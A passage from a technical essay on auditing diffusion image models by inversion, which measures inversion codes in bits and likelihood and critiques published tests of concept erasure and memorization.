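The comparison has no row for faces, so it can't be used to compute a difference score. Still, the diffusion models' results vary very little across the four datasets. Ramachandran and colleagues measured each dataset's distance from the training faces based on how easily a classifier tells the two apart. The distance was 1.98 for ordinary photographs and 2.28 for quick drawings, yet the diffusion autoencoder's PSNR differed by only 0.1 dB between the two.

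Ramachandran and colleagues attribute the advantage over GANs to the absence of "prior holes", regions that the model's sampling distribution covers but inverted codes almost never reach. They argue that the codes must match the distribution from which the model samples because the noising process ends in a standard Gaussian. But the noising process contains no trained network, so the argument would apply equally to an untrained model. Noising a picture all the way to a Gaussian draw also erases it, so this process can't by itself produce a code that reconstructs the picture at 32 dB. And if inverted codes from every domain followed the same Gaussian, the linear classifier in the dog experiment could not have separated them.

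Code size is a simpler explanation. The diffusion autoencoder keeps both a noise array and a semantic code from a separate encoder. The semantic code counts as an auxiliary parameter and would be worth swapping between images. For the other two diffusion models, the paper says only that "a decoding step" reconstructs the image. If that step runs the decoder of their own autoencoder on the encoded image, the denoiser doesn't affect the result, and these scores measure the autoencoder.

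### Cars in a face generator

Researchers met the same problem earlier with GANs, even though a GAN's code is usually much smaller than the picture. In *Image2StyleGAN*, Abdal, Qin and Wonka (2019) used StyleGAN, a face generator that normally turns one vector of 512 numbers into a 1024×1024 picture. Optimizing that vector gave poor results. They then gave each of the generator's 18 layers its own vector, which brought the code to 9,216 numbers, about 0.3% of the number of pixel values. With this code, the face generator reproduced cats, dogs, paintings and cars reasonably well.

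This time the domains differed clearly. In a test on 25 images, with the better of two starting points for each class, the final loss was 2.4 times as high for cats as for faces, 2.7 times for dogs, 4.1 times for cars and 11 times for paintings. Distance from the training domain can't be the only reason, because Abdal and colleagues chose the paintings for their face-like structure and the cars for having none. The paintings may have contained more detail that was hard to fit, so a control target should match the real one in complexity.

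In the untrained-network control, where the generator had random weights, the same optimization gave poor pictures. Training therefore mattered, but it can't have taught the generator about cars, since the generator was trained on faces. It more likely supplied general-purpose filters for edges, colours and textures. An auditor who ran only this control would have seen a large drop in image quality and might have concluded that the generator had learned about whatever it reproduced.

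The generator produced a convincing face from a code halfway between those of two faces. But blends between two non-face pictures failed, and blends between different classes showed the contours of human faces. Abdal and colleagues suspect that the early layers always form something like a face and the later ones paint over it. They conclude that the method can embed any type of image, but that only face embeddings are meaningful.

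Zhu, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *In-Domain GAN Inversion for Real Image Editing*, responded by restricting the code. They trained an encoder $E$ that maps real pictures to codes for the fixed generator $G$, and then optimized each picture's code $z$ with an extra penalty,

$$\lambda\,\lVert z-E(G(z))\rVert .$$

The penalty is small when the encoder maps the generated image to nearly the same code that produced it. Without the penalty ($\lambda=0$), reconstructions were best, but edits such as adding eyeglasses were worse. Raising $\lambda$ to 40 improved the edits and worsened the reconstructions, and the final setting was $\lambda=2$. On 500 faces, the method's mean squared error was 0.030, compared with 0.026 for *Image2StyleGAN*, but its edited and blended faces were more realistic as measured by FID.

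They then inverted a bedroom with the face generator. *Image2StyleGAN* recovered the bedroom, which they describe as overfitting its pixels. Their own method left the outline of a face in the picture. This visible failure helps someone who wants to know what the generator learned, because the out-of-domain control now gives different results for a face and a bedroom. The drawback is that their method reconstructs faces slightly less accurately.

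## Measuring the code in bits and by its likelihood

A count of stored numbers ignores their precision and how much each one affects the image. Counting bits accounts for precision, and removing bits until the reconstruction gets worse shows which parts of the code it depends on.

### From numbers to bits

A 512×512 photograph has 262,144 pixels. Its latent in Stable Diffusion 1.4 has 16,384 numbers, which at 16 bits each take 262,144 bits, or one bit per pixel.

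| Code | Bits | Bits per pixel |
|---|---|---|
| Null-text optimization, noise and 50 embeddings | 47,570,944 | 181.5 |
| Starting latent and 50 noise maps (51 arrays) | 13,369,344 | 51 |
| Uncompressed photograph, 8 bits per colour value | 6,291,456 | 24 |
| EDICT pair in double precision | 2,097,152 | 8 |
| Starting noise alone | 262,144 | 1 |
| One learned word | 12,288 | 0.05 |
| 1,000 steps, 256 noise choices each | 7,992 | 0.03 |

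Every code except the EDICT pair and the noise choices uses 16 bits per number. The noise maps take more than twice as many bits as the uncompressed photograph. The compression method in the last row produces recognizable copies of photographs with fewer bits than a single word learned by textual inversion. A learned word therefore has enough bits for a recognizable copy, but whether it can hold one depends on how much its vector controls the image.

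A code of $b$ bits can select at most $2^b$ pictures, whatever network decodes it. This bound holds however far the sampler stretches distances, whereas the volume argument for short codes needed a limit on that stretching.

### Drawing a curve of fidelity against bits

An auditor can shrink a code in several ways:

- **Rounding.** Store each number with fewer bits. Each bit removed doubles the rounding error, which costs about 6 dB in the stored array. The loss in the picture may be larger or smaller, because the sampler can amplify or suppress the error, so the auditor has to regenerate the image each time.
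- **Truncation.** Drop the entries that matter least, or replace the noise maps at some steps with noise from a seeded generator. In null-text optimization, the embeddings for the noisiest steps are good candidates, because they barely differ from that of the empty caption.
- **Fewer steps.** Repeat the inversion with fewer sampling steps, which leaves fewer arrays to store.

Plotting the latent fidelity $F$ from the control runs against file size gives a curve. Each point is an upper limit on the bits the picture needs at that fidelity, because a better encoder might use fewer.

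The model's contribution is the number of bits it saves at equal fidelity:

$$S_{\text{bits}}(F)=B_{\text{without}}(F)-B_{\text{with}}(F).$$

The codec (a program that compresses and decompresses images) used for $B_{\text{without}}$ determines what the saving measures. A conventional codec such as JPEG has neither a denoiser nor a trained autoencoder, so the saving combines the contributions of both. Compressing the encoded latent without a denoiser isolates what the denoiser adds. For a claim about particular content, $B_{\text{without}}$ should come from the same method with a denoiser that was not trained on that content.

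Information theory gives a reference line for this plot. If the latent's numbers were independent Gaussian draws, no code could achieve more than about 6 dB of average fidelity per bit per number, so a fidelity of 10 dB would take at least 27,200 bits. A method that does better than this limit on photographs is using regularities in them, but a codec without a diffusion model may use some of the same ones.

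### Choosing noise from a codebook

Ohayon, Manor and colleagues (2025), in *Compressed Image Generation with Denoising Diffusion Codebook Models*, store choices of noise instead of the noise itself. Their method, DDCM, gives each step of a stochastic sampler a fixed list of $K$ random noise arrays, which sender and receiver both generate from the same seed. To compress a picture, the sender compares the denoiser's current guess $\hat z_0$ with the target latent $z_0$ and picks the array that points most nearly towards what is missing:

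$$k_t=\arg\max_k\,\bigl\langle C_t(k),\,z_0-\hat z_0\bigr\rangle .$$

The receiver runs the same sampler and looks up the chosen arrays. Both sides use the same starting noise, and the final step adds no noise, so the code has $(T-1)\log_2K$ bits. With $T=1{,}000$ and $K=256$, that is 999×8 = 7,992 bits, about 1/1,700 of the bits in the 51 stored arrays.

Each choice gives very little control. The correlation between a random array of 16,384 numbers and the missing part is typically about 1/128, and the best of 256 arrays reaches only about 2.8/128. A stored noise map can move the latent anywhere in one step, but with a DDCM code, most of the picture has to come from the denoiser.

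Ohayon and colleagues also generated new images by choosing from the lists at random. With 64 arrays per step, the images scored about as well on FID as those from ordinary sampling. Any image made this way has an exact code of 6,000 bits, counting a random choice of starting noise. Because this code is smaller than the target, an exact match would be strong evidence that the model had generated the picture.

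For real photographs at around 0.1 bits per pixel, DDCM had a lower FID than every other codec in the comparison, including the conventional codec BPG. But FID compares collections of images rather than each reconstruction with its original, so an auditor should measure the saving in bits at equal PSNR or latent fidelity.

*Turbo-DDCM* (Vaisman, Ohayon and colleagues, 2025) is a faster version that adds up many arrays from the list at each step, each with a plus or minus sign, and so needs over 92% fewer steps for comparable quality. *Zero-shot diffusion image compression with sectioned codebooks and one channel code* (Padhya, 2026) compared Turbo-DDCM with a new way of organizing the lists, measuring it on 24 photographs from the Kodak test set, cropped to 512×512.

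| Bits per image | Bits per latent value | Turbo-DDCM, PSNR (dB) | Padhya's version, PSNR (dB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,600 | 0.65 | 23.21 | 23.72 |
| 21,600 | 1.3 | 24.64 | 24.95 |
| 50,800 | 3.1 | 25.79 | 25.96 |

Padhya's version divides each step's code into sections and, for each section, picks the best array from a separate list of about a million. It needs 16 to 21% fewer bits at equal PSNR with the same diffusion model and weights, so none of the saving reflects what the model learned. An auditor comparing two models therefore has to use the same encoder for both.

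Padhya derives a limit on how closely $b$ bits can align a step's noise with the missing part of the latent, and comparing the encoder with this limit gives an estimate of how much it wastes. On a measure based on the squared correlation, Turbo-DDCM reaches 66% of the limit at 900 bits per step, and the sectioned version reaches 83%.

The curve flattens near the autoencoder floor. Going from 21,600 to 50,800 bits adds only 1.15 dB, so pixel comparisons there understate how much information the code holds. The floor must also be measured on the same crops and with the same autoencoder as the scores compared with it. *Lossy Compression with Pretrained Diffusion Models* (Vonderfecht and Liu, 2025) reports a Kodak floor of 25.7 dB for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1. That is slightly below Turbo-DDCM's best score here, which suggests that the two test setups differed.

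### Paying only for the denoiser's errors

Vonderfecht and Liu built the first complete implementation of DiffC, an algorithm that others had proposed earlier. It transmits a series of progressively cleaner latents. At each step the sender knows the photograph, so it can compute the ideal mean $\mu^*_t$ for the next latent, and the receiver computes the model's mean $\mu_t$. The sender then describes a random draw from its own Gaussian by pointing to a suitable draw from the receiver's. When both have standard deviation $\sigma_t$, the ideal cost is

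$$\frac{\lVert\mu^*_t-\mu_t\rVert^2}{2\sigma_t^2\ln2}\ \text{bits},$$

the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions. CycleDiffusion's noise maps contain the same difference, $(\mu^*_t-\mu_t)/\sigma_t$, plus fresh noise. Storing the maps as numbers spends most of the bits on that noise. DiffC gets the noise from a shared random generator and pays only for the difference, which shrinks as the denoiser improves.

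Bits can therefore separate models that reconstruct equally well. In the one-number example from the discussion of noise maps, the mean $0.9z$ needed the maps 5.8 and 6.4, and the mean 0 needed 4 and 10. As Kimishima and Zhou (2026), in *Flux as a Codec*, explain, an ideal code for a value $x$ with probability $p(x)$ takes about $-\log_2p(x)$ bits. For a standard Gaussian rounded to a fixed precision, that is $n^2/(2\ln2)$ plus a constant. The constants cancel, and

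$$\frac{(4^2+10^2)-(5.8^2+6.4^2)}{2\ln2}\approx30\ \text{bits}.$$

The model with the better mean needs a code 30 bits shorter.

Kimishima and Zhou separate the total cost into the information that a noisy latent carries about the image and an excess due to the denoiser's errors. Adding the two parts gives a formula that needs no compression software:

$$C(\gamma)=\frac{1}{2\ln2}\int_0^{\gamma}\mathbb E\,\lVert z_0-\hat z_0\rVert^2\,d\gamma' ,$$

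where $\gamma$ is the signal-to-noise ratio of the last latent sent, in terms of power. For a single picture, an auditor can mix in noise at many levels, average the squared error of the denoiser's guess over several draws, and add up the results.

Suppose the latent has 16,384 numbers with unit variance, and sending stops at $\gamma=1$, when signal and noise are equally strong. A simple rule with no training, which treats the numbers as independent Gaussians and scales down the noisy latent, needs 8,192 bits, so a trained denoiser should need fewer. The denoiser that always outputs zero has an exact DDIM inversion, but it would need about 63,000 bits even if sending started from the noisiest latent in Stable Diffusion's schedule.

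Vonderfecht and Liu's implementation of DiffC needs up to 30% more bits than an ideal version to reach the same PSNR. Each step uses anywhere from a quarter of a bit near pure noise to thousands of bits near the clean image, so stopping before the last steps shortens the code a great deal. The receiver then removes the remaining noise with a deterministic sampler. Reducing the schedule from 163 steps to 54 lowered quality only slightly.

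Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1 performed about equally on Kodak, as did SDXL and FLUX on a set of larger photographs. FLUX's main advantage was at higher bit rates, where its autoencoder allows up to 32.4 dB on Kodak, compared with 28.8 dB for SDXL's. Readers comparing final scores at high bit rates could therefore mistake a difference between autoencoders for a difference between denoisers.

For Stable Diffusion, Vonderfecht and Liu got better results by using the bits for DiffC than by using them for a caption. Ohayon and colleagues added automatic captions of up to 480 bits to DDCM, and compression got worse. These results concern ordinary photographs and mostly generic captions. To test whether a model links a particular caption to a particular picture, an auditor can compute $C$, in bits, with that caption, with an empty one and with an unrelated one. The number of bits the right caption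 saves directly measures the link.

Images reconstructed from very short codes need a close check for fidelity. Kimishima and Zhou found that at about 0.01 bits per pixel, several codecs lost local structure and filled the gaps with plausible invented content. Such details come from the model, but they show what it tends to generate for pictures of that kind and are not evidence that it contained information about this particular picture.

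### Why the most likely noise is not typical noise

Bits measure how much a code contains. To judge whether the model would plausibly have sampled the starting noise, researchers often compute its log-density under the standard Gaussian:

$$\log p(z_T)=-\frac d2\log(2\pi)-\frac12\lVert z_T\rVert^2 .$$

The array's entries appear only through the squared length $\lVert z_T\rVert^2$. For a Gaussian draw this has mean $d$ and variance $2d$, so at $d=16{,}384$ a typical log-density is

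$$-15{,}056-8{,}192=-23{,}248,$$

with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{d/2}\approx90$. The highest possible value is −15,056, and it belongs to an array of zeros, which the sampler would practically never draw.

The same thing happens with a biased coin. If it lands heads 60% of the time, the most likely sequence of 1,000 tosses is all heads, but almost every real sequence has around 600 heads because there are vastly more such sequences. In 16,384 dimensions, there is far more volume away from the centre than near it, so almost all Gaussian draws have a length close to $\sqrt d=128$, with a standard deviation of about 0.7. A log-density well above −23,248 is therefore as suspicious as one well below it.

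Mokady and colleagues treat a higher log-density as better, which is part of their reason for inverting at $w=1$. Their supplement plots the mean log-density of DDIM-inverted noise for guidance scales from 1 to 8. The plot's axis is labelled from −23,200 to −22,800, entirely above the typical value. An array at −22,800 has a length of about 124 and is five standard deviations from typical, while one at −23,200 is only half a standard deviation away. If the curve stays within the labelled range, raising the guidance scale lowered the log-density towards the typical value, so the plot doesn't show that the noise became less Gaussian. Their other reason for $w=1$, more accurate reconstruction, still holds.

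The one-sided reading can be misleading. For example, the "noise" that the zero denoiser gives is a faint copy of the photograph's latent, yet it has a log-density near −15,100, almost the maximum.

A two-sided test would reject this array, but scaling it up to length 128 would make it pass. An array of +1s and −1s arranged as a silhouette would also pass, since its length is exactly 128. Shuffling an array's entries never changes the result.

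Nor is this the likelihood of the image under the model. For an ideal deterministic sampler $G$ with derivative matrix $J_G$, the two are related by

$$\log p_{\text{model}}(z_0)=\log p(z_T)-\log\lvert\det J_G(z_T)\rvert .$$

The last term accounts for how much the sampler stretches the region around the noise. Two models can map the same picture to equally typical noise and still give the picture very different densities. So when an audit of an erased concept reports the likelihood of the recovered noise, that number alone does not give the model's density for the picture.

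### Correlations in inverted noise

In *There and Back Again*, Staniszewski, Kuciński and Deja (2024) studied how the entries are arranged. They generated images from known noise, inverted them with DDIM, and compared the recovered noise with the original. They averaged the 20 largest absolute correlations between entries within 8×8 patches.

| Model | Original noise | Inverted noise | Generated image or its latent |
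|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFloyd IF, 64×64 pixels | 0.039 | 0.498 | 0.936 |
| ImageNet model, 256×256 pixels | 0.039 | 0.161 | 0.960 |
| SDXL | 0.036 | 0.155 | 0.637 |
| Latent model of faces | 0.039 | 0.045 | 0.645 |

The problem is severe in some models and barely visible in the face model, so an auditor has to measure it for each model.

The inverted noise differed most from Gaussian noise where the picture was smooth, as in sky, sea or a plain wall. Gaussian noise has a standard deviation of 1 everywhere. In DeepFloyd IF's inverted noise, the standard deviation was 0.46 in smooth regions and 0.72 elsewhere. In SDXL's, it was 0.87 in smooth regions and 0.96 elsewhere. Staniszewski and colleagues found that most of the error in smooth regions arose in the first 10% of inversion steps, when the denoiser's predictions there were also less varied than during generation.

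Staniszewski and colleagues remedy this by skipping those steps. They add random noise to the clean image, as in training, and start DDIM inversion from the noisy image. The sampler doesn't need the added noise again, so the code is still just the starting noise and the caption. With 50 steps in DiT, a latent model trained on ImageNet, the correlation and the mean absolute reconstruction error changed as follows.

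| Inversion steps replaced | Correlation | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.07 |
| 5 | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| 10 | 0.04 | 0.15 |

Replacing one step lowered the correlation to the level of random noise without changing the rounded error, so the visible traces of the picture weren't needed for the reconstruction. In SDXL, replacing two steps lowered the correlation from 0.16 to 0.09, close to the 0.08 of random noise in that test, but it also lowered PSNR from 27.6 to 25.7 dB.

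The correlations also affect the images the model generates from a new caption. Staniszewski and colleagues regenerated images under different captions and saved the regions that had been smooth in the original as lossless PNG files. With DeepFloyd IF, these regions took 17.9 bits per pixel when generation started from the original noise, 14.9 from the inverted noise and 17.4 after two steps had been replaced. Smooth areas of the original had carried over into the new image, so an auditor should not attribute a plain background to the model when it survives a change of caption.

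### Tests beyond length

To support the claim that the model would plausibly sample a code, the starting noise should pass several tests besides the two-sided length test:

- **Spread by region.** The standard deviation should be close to 1 in every channel, and in smooth and detailed parts of the picture separately. A correct total length can hide low values in the sky and high values elsewhere.
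- **Distribution of values.** A histogram of the entries should follow the Gaussian curve, which would catch the array of +1s and −1s.
- **Correlation between entries.** Neighbouring entries and different channels should be no more correlated than in random draws. For stored noise maps, the test should also compare neighbouring steps, where edit-friendly maps fail.
- **Resemblance to the picture.** The correlation between the starting noise and the picture's own latent would expose a scaled copy. Genuine noise may also correlate with the image that the sampler makes from it, so the right baseline is the model's own samples.

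For each test, the auditor should run the same calculation on many random arrays of the same size, because an average of the strongest correlations is above zero even for pure noise. For SDXL, this baseline was 0.036 in one of the experiments above and 0.08 in another.

Statistical tests detect only the patterns they are designed to detect, so the auditor should also generate new images from the noise. Staniszewski and colleagues blended pairs of noise arrays and generated images from the blends. With original noise, image quality stayed steady across the blend. With DDIM-inverted noise, quality and variety fell towards the middle, and replacing the first two inversion steps reduced this decline. For a real photograph, the auditor can blend its inverted noise with fresh random arrays and compare the resulting images with those generated from blends of random arrays alone.

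## Judging published claims about erased concepts and memorized images

Concept erasure changes a trained model so that it stops generating a particular concept, such as nudity or one painter's style. Developers usually check this by prompting the model with the concept's name and inspecting the images. A model can pass that check and still produce the concept from other inputs, so several research groups have tested erased models by inversion. They take a picture of the erased concept, look for starting noise from which the erased model regenerates that picture, and often treat success as evidence that the concept is still in the weights.

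### The claim in *Memories of Forgotten Concepts*

Rusanovsky, Malnick and colleagues (2024), in *Memories of Forgotten Concepts*, tested nine erasure methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4. The erased concepts were nudity, Van Gogh's style, churches, garbage trucks, parachutes and tench (a freshwater fish). They hypothesized that if a concept is properly erased, no likely starting noise should generate a high-quality picture of it.

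For each picture, they ran ReNoise, which solves each inversion step by repeated substitution, with 50 steps and the picture's caption. They then regenerated the picture and recorded its PSNR and the negative log-likelihood (NLL) of the starting noise under the standard Gaussian. A random draw from that Gaussian has an NLL of about 23,250.

Let $E$ be the pictures of the erased concept, $R$ a reference set of COCO photographs, and $\mathcal N$ random noise. The relative distance is

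$$d_{\mathcal N}(E,R)=\frac{\mathrm{EMD}(\mathrm{NLL}(E),\mathrm{NLL}(\mathcal N))}{\mathrm{EMD}(\mathrm{NLL}(R),\mathrm{NLL}(\mathcal N))},$$

where the earth mover's distance (EMD) measures how far one histogram must shift to become the other. A value near 1 means that the concept's starting noises are about as close to random noise as those of ordinary photographs. Successful erasure should give a high value.

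Mean PSNR was above 25 dB for every method and concept. The largest relative distance was 2.49 (2.43 in the results table), for parachutes with a method called ESD. Rusanovsky and colleagues conclude that the models still contain information about the concepts.

The published relative distances are consistent with squared distances, which exaggerate the gaps. Rusanovsky and colleagues illustrate a relative distance of 2.49 with a plot in which the mean NLL is 25,900 for erased pictures, 24,900 for reference pictures and 23,200 for random noise. The erased pictures are 2,700 above random noise and the reference pictures are 1,700 above it, a ratio of 1.6. Squaring that ratio gives about 2.5.

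### What the code contains

With a deterministic sampler, ReNoise stores only a starting noise and a caption, so $k/d=1$ and there are no auxiliary parameters. The starting noise alone can still encode any latent, so an accurate solver should give a high PSNR whether or not the model represents the concept.

Rusanovsky and colleagues repeated the nudity test with null-text optimization and got reconstructions at 27 to 30 dB. They say their analysis also holds for this method, but the NLL covers only the starting noise, not the nearly three million numbers that the optimization tunes.

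### The unerased model as a control

Rusanovsky and colleagues ran the same test on the original model, and this is the most informative control in the study. The table lists the original model's scores beside the range across the erased models.

| Concept | PSNR, original (dB) | PSNR, erased (dB) | Relative distance, original | Relative distance, erased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 34.21 | 34.05–34.32 | 1.37 | 0.54–1.45 |
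| Parachute | 32.47 | 32.33–32.50 | 2.17 | 1.77–2.43 |
| Tench | 31.41 | 31.41 | 0.52 | 0.42–1.03 |
| Garbage truck | 28.97 | 28.93–29.01 | 1.98 | 1.05–1.98 |
| Church | 28.71 | 28.71–28.76 | 2.06 | 1.78–2.17 |
| Van Gogh | 27.61 | 27.27–27.61 | 1.76 | 1.18–1.77 |

Erasure changed PSNR by at most 0.34 dB, and on tench all eight models scored 31.41 dB. Rusanovsky and colleagues read the near-equality as a sign that the erased models still have the concept. But the scores would also be nearly equal if the autoencoder caused nearly all the remaining error, since every model shares it. They attribute the differences between concepts to texture, because brushstrokes and bricks are harder to reproduce than skin or sky, but texture could equally explain differences in autoencoder error. The preprint doesn't report the PSNR from the autoencoder alone, so a reader can't tell how much the denoiser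 affected the score.

The reference photographs are another control, but the tables give PSNR only for the erased concepts, so readers can't compute a difference score like the one used for scrambled targets.

### Can likelihood carry the claim?

Rusanovsky and colleagues don't rely on reconstruction alone. They acknowledge that inversion may seem too powerful for the task, but answer that an unusual picture gets less likely noise and a worse reconstruction. To show this, they cut a church photograph into small patches, shuffled them, and inverted the shuffled picture in a model from which the church concept had been erased. Shuffling raised the NLL from 23,050 to 23,890 and lowered the PSNR from 26.3 dB to 15 dB. In another example, a picture generated from very unlikely noise was reconstructed with a PSNR of 19.6 dB.

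This is a fair reply to the charge that the test accepts everything. But both examples compare ordinary photographs with images that don't look like photographs, while the dispute is about images of churches in a model that may or may not retain the concept of a church. Much of the 15 dB may also come from the autoencoder, which compresses shuffled patches badly.

The NLL difference is less decisive than it looks, because a shuffled church is about as likely as an intact one when measured by relative distance. The shuffled church lies about 640 above the typical value. Squaring 640 and dividing by the reference distances in the tables for church-erased models gives a relative distance between 1.3 and 2.4, while sets of intact churches scored 1.78 to 2.17.

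The term "high likelihood" can also mislead. For a model with nudity erased by EraseDiff, the mean NLL was 24,400 for the nudity pictures and 24,900 for the reference photographs from COCO. The NLL of random draws has a standard deviation of about 90, so these means are roughly 13 and 18 standard deviations above the average for random draws. The sampler would practically never draw such noise. Rusanovsky and colleagues show only that the noise recovered from the nudity pictures is about as likely as the noise recovered from the COCO photographs, which is a much weaker claim. NLL also can't detect a picture left visible in the noise, because it depends only on the noise array's Euclidean length.

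Even in the original model, from which nothing had been erased, the relative distance ranges from 0.52 to 2.17, so most of the variation comes from the pictures. In 28 of the tables' 42 combinations of method and concept, the relative distance is lower than in the original model. Taken literally, this would mean that erasure made the concept more accessible. Rusanovsky and colleagues suggest that values below 1 indicate that the words were erased but the concept remains in the model. That can't explain the result for tench, where the original model also scores below 1.

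The ratio can also mislead because it depends on the reference distance as well as the concept distance. ESD's record score on parachutes is higher than the original model's 2.17, even though ESD brought the parachute noises closer to random noise (a distance of 386,000, down from 453,100). The ratio rose because the reference photographs moved proportionally closer still. With EraseDiff on nudity, the concept's distance grew more than fivefold and the reference distance grew almost fourteenfold, so the ratio fell to 0.54. The first increase alone would suggest strong erasure, but the two together suggest general damage to the model, which the ratio doesn't show.

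With the denoiser that always outputs zero, PSNR reaches the autoencoder floor. Every recovered noise has an NLL near 15,100, for both churches and COCO photographs, so the relative distance is almost exactly 1. Judged only by PSNR and relative distance, this network would appear to remember every concept, even though it has learned nothing. Readers could see the problem from the raw NLL values, which is a good reason to publish them beside the ratio.

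Solver settings also affect the result. With ten substitution passes instead of five, the intact church was reconstructed at a PSNR of 16.9 dB. Rusanovsky and colleagues chose five because it gave both a high PSNR and usable likelihoods. If an experimenter also turns on ReNoise's penalty for non-Gaussian noise, the optimizer partly determines the likelihood that the study then measures.

### Many seeds for one picture

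Rusanovsky and colleagues also found at least ten distinct starting noises for each of five pictures per concept. They started from unrelated COCO photographs, optimized each one's latent until the decoder turned it into the target picture, and inverted the resulting latents. The average cosine distance between the noises was 0.6 to 0.8, where 1 would mean unrelated. They take the existence of so many such noises as a sign that complete erasure may be intractable.

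An ideal deterministic sampler never takes two different starting noises to the same latent, so the different seeds must lead to different latents that decode to nearly the same picture. The variety of seeds comes from the decoder, which erasure methods normally don't change, and the distances between seeds are similar in the original model.

The headline figures don't apply to this experiment. Mean PSNR fell as low as 22.8 dB, and the relative distance for Van Gogh pictures under ESD reached 6.57, compared with 4.89 in the original model. Rusanovsky and colleagues also say that the seeds lie on a sphere around the picture's original seed, because for one picture the distances from the original seed averaged 152, with a standard deviation of 2.7. But nearly constant distances are normal for arrays this large. Independent random draws are about 181 apart, with a standard deviation of about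 1.

### The missing control

The preprint and its appendices do not include controls with a concept that Stable Diffusion 1.4 never learned, a model trained without the erased concept, or an untrained denoiser. The appendix to the conference version also covers other architectures and inversion methods, so reviewers should check it before saying that the final study lacks a control.

A suitable control would use photographs of an object designed after the training data was collected. The photographs would need to match the erased concept's pictures in smoothness and detail. If the original model regenerates these photographs at around 30 dB with a relative distance between 1 and 2, the test can't show whether a model still retains a concept.

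Later work makes that outcome plausible. In *TINA+*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report that even a randomly initialized diffusion model can be inverted to reproduce the target concept. They still argue that current erasure methods leave visual knowledge behind, but warn that an image's resemblance to the concept isn't enough to prove it.

The conference version of *Memories of Forgotten Concepts* contains something close to a removal test. It compares pictures that erased models generated from arbitrary noise with pictures they generated from the recovered noise, and the concept appears with the recovered noise. If the captions were the same, only the noise differed within each pair. A defender of the claim can say that the recovered noise draws out knowledge still in the weights, while a sceptic can say that the noise itself carries a copy of the image. Both explanations fit these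 pictures, but they predict different results for a concept the model never learned.

### M-ErasureBench

In *M-ErasureBench*, Weng, Liao and colleagues (2025) compare text prompts with inverted noise on a larger scale. They use Stable Diffusion 1.4 to generate 150 pictures for each of ten everyday categories, such as airplanes and cats, then test three erasure methods. ESD fine-tunes the denoiser to steer away from the concept, UCE edits the weights that read the text, and Receler adds training against adversarial prompts. The score is the percentage of outputs in which an object detector finds the erased concept.

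In the white-box setting, the erased model performs both the inversion and the regeneration. In the black-box setting, the original model performs the inversion and the erased model regenerates the picture.

| Starting noise | Prompt | ESD | UCE | Receler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Names the concept | 26.5 | 18.5 | 15.0 |
| White-box inversion | Empty | 92.9 | 94.9 | 94.4 |
| White-box inversion | Names the concept | 57.5 | 91.2 | 59.7 |
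| Black-box inversion | Empty | 57.3 | 95.2 | 79.0 |
| Black-box inversion | Names the concept | 39.5 | 34.7 | 28.0 |

Weng and colleagues conclude that current methods disrupt the link between text and image without fully removing the concept. But they justify the test by saying that an inverted latent "inherently preserves concept-related information". If so, the concept could come from the latent, so a high score would not be evidence about the weights.

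The scores partly support this. The two ESD rows with an empty prompt use the same weights but different starting noise, and the score rises from 57.3 to 92.9, so the noise accounts for the 36-point difference. The detector found the concept in 96.1% of the original model's prompted pictures, so the white-box scores are close to what plain copying would give. Guidance has no effect with an empty prompt, which makes DDIM inversion fairly accurate. UCE's black-box score is probably high because its edits target the concept's name, so with an empty prompt the edited model behaves much like the original.

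Weng and colleagues also propose a defence that can serve as a removal test. During generation, it locates the concept in the partly denoised latent and replaces that region with fresh noise. In the white-box setting with an empty prompt, the scores fell to 35.1 for ESD, 54.5 for UCE and 42.2 for Receler. The weights were unchanged, so many of the reappearances depended on what the latent contained. Drawing further conclusions would require applying the same replacement to the original model, because it might not redraw the missing airplane with an empty prompt either.

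The inversion tables don't include the original model or any category it had never learned. Other studies have found that optimized embeddings can also regenerate erased concepts.

### Asking the model to supply what is missing

A better test withholds part of the image from the model. Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, distinguish between two possible effects of erasure, which might interfere with the guidance that leads the model to a concept or lower the probability that the model generates the concept at all. Reconstructing an image from fitted noise can't show which has happened, because such noise exists in both cases.

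One test in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* masks part of a picture and has the erased model fill it in. A model with no knowledge of the concept should not fill it in correctly. Some methods that had resisted adversarial prompts looked less thorough on this test. Task Vectors, for example, got inpainting scores comparable to those of less robust methods.

Filling in a masked region is stronger evidence than a full reconstruction because the model doesn't receive the masked pixels. It can still use the visible part, since much of a church can be inferred from one half of it. Another test starts the erased model from an image that the original model has already denoised for 5 or 10 of 50 steps, which may already contain the layout. Both tests also need to be run on a model that never learned the concept, to show how much a model can produce from context alone.

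### A memorization measure that limits the code

Memorization is a narrower question than concept knowledge: will the model reproduce one particular picture in ordinary use? Ma, Li and colleagues (2024), in *An Inversion-based Measure of Memorization for Diffusion Models*, look for a whole distribution of starting noises, every draw from which must reproduce the picture. A copy-detection network judges whether it does. Their score, InvMM, is the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence between such a distribution and the standard Gaussian. For independent entries with means $\mu_i$ and standard deviations $\sigma_i$, it is

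$$\frac12\sum_i\bigl(\mu_i^2+\sigma_i^2-\log\sigma_i^2-1\bigr).$$

If ordinary noise always produces the picture, memorization is complete, and the score is 0 because every $\mu_i$ can be 0 and every $\sigma_i$ can be 1. If only one exact array works, each $\sigma_i$ must shrink to 0 and the score goes to infinity. Suppose a picture returns only when all 16,384 entries vary around the values of some typical noise array with a standard deviation of at most 0.01. The score is then about 75,000 nats, or 109,000 bits.

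The method fits 32,768 numbers, twice as many as ReNoise stores, so it would look worse if judged by $k/d$ alone. But it limits how much information those numbers may carry, and a code that spells out the picture needs more information than one that relies on the network to produce it.

The method's results depend heavily on the limit. On Stable Diffusion, the method could not invert some ordinary pictures under the normal settings, but it inverted them almost perfectly with no penalty on the divergence. The supplement to *An Inversion-based Measure of Memorization for Diffusion Models* acknowledges that it is possible to invert everything in Stable Diffusion. With the penalty fixed at full weight, the method failed on over 92% of pictures from two sets of faces, so Ma and colleagues adjust the weight for each picture during the search.

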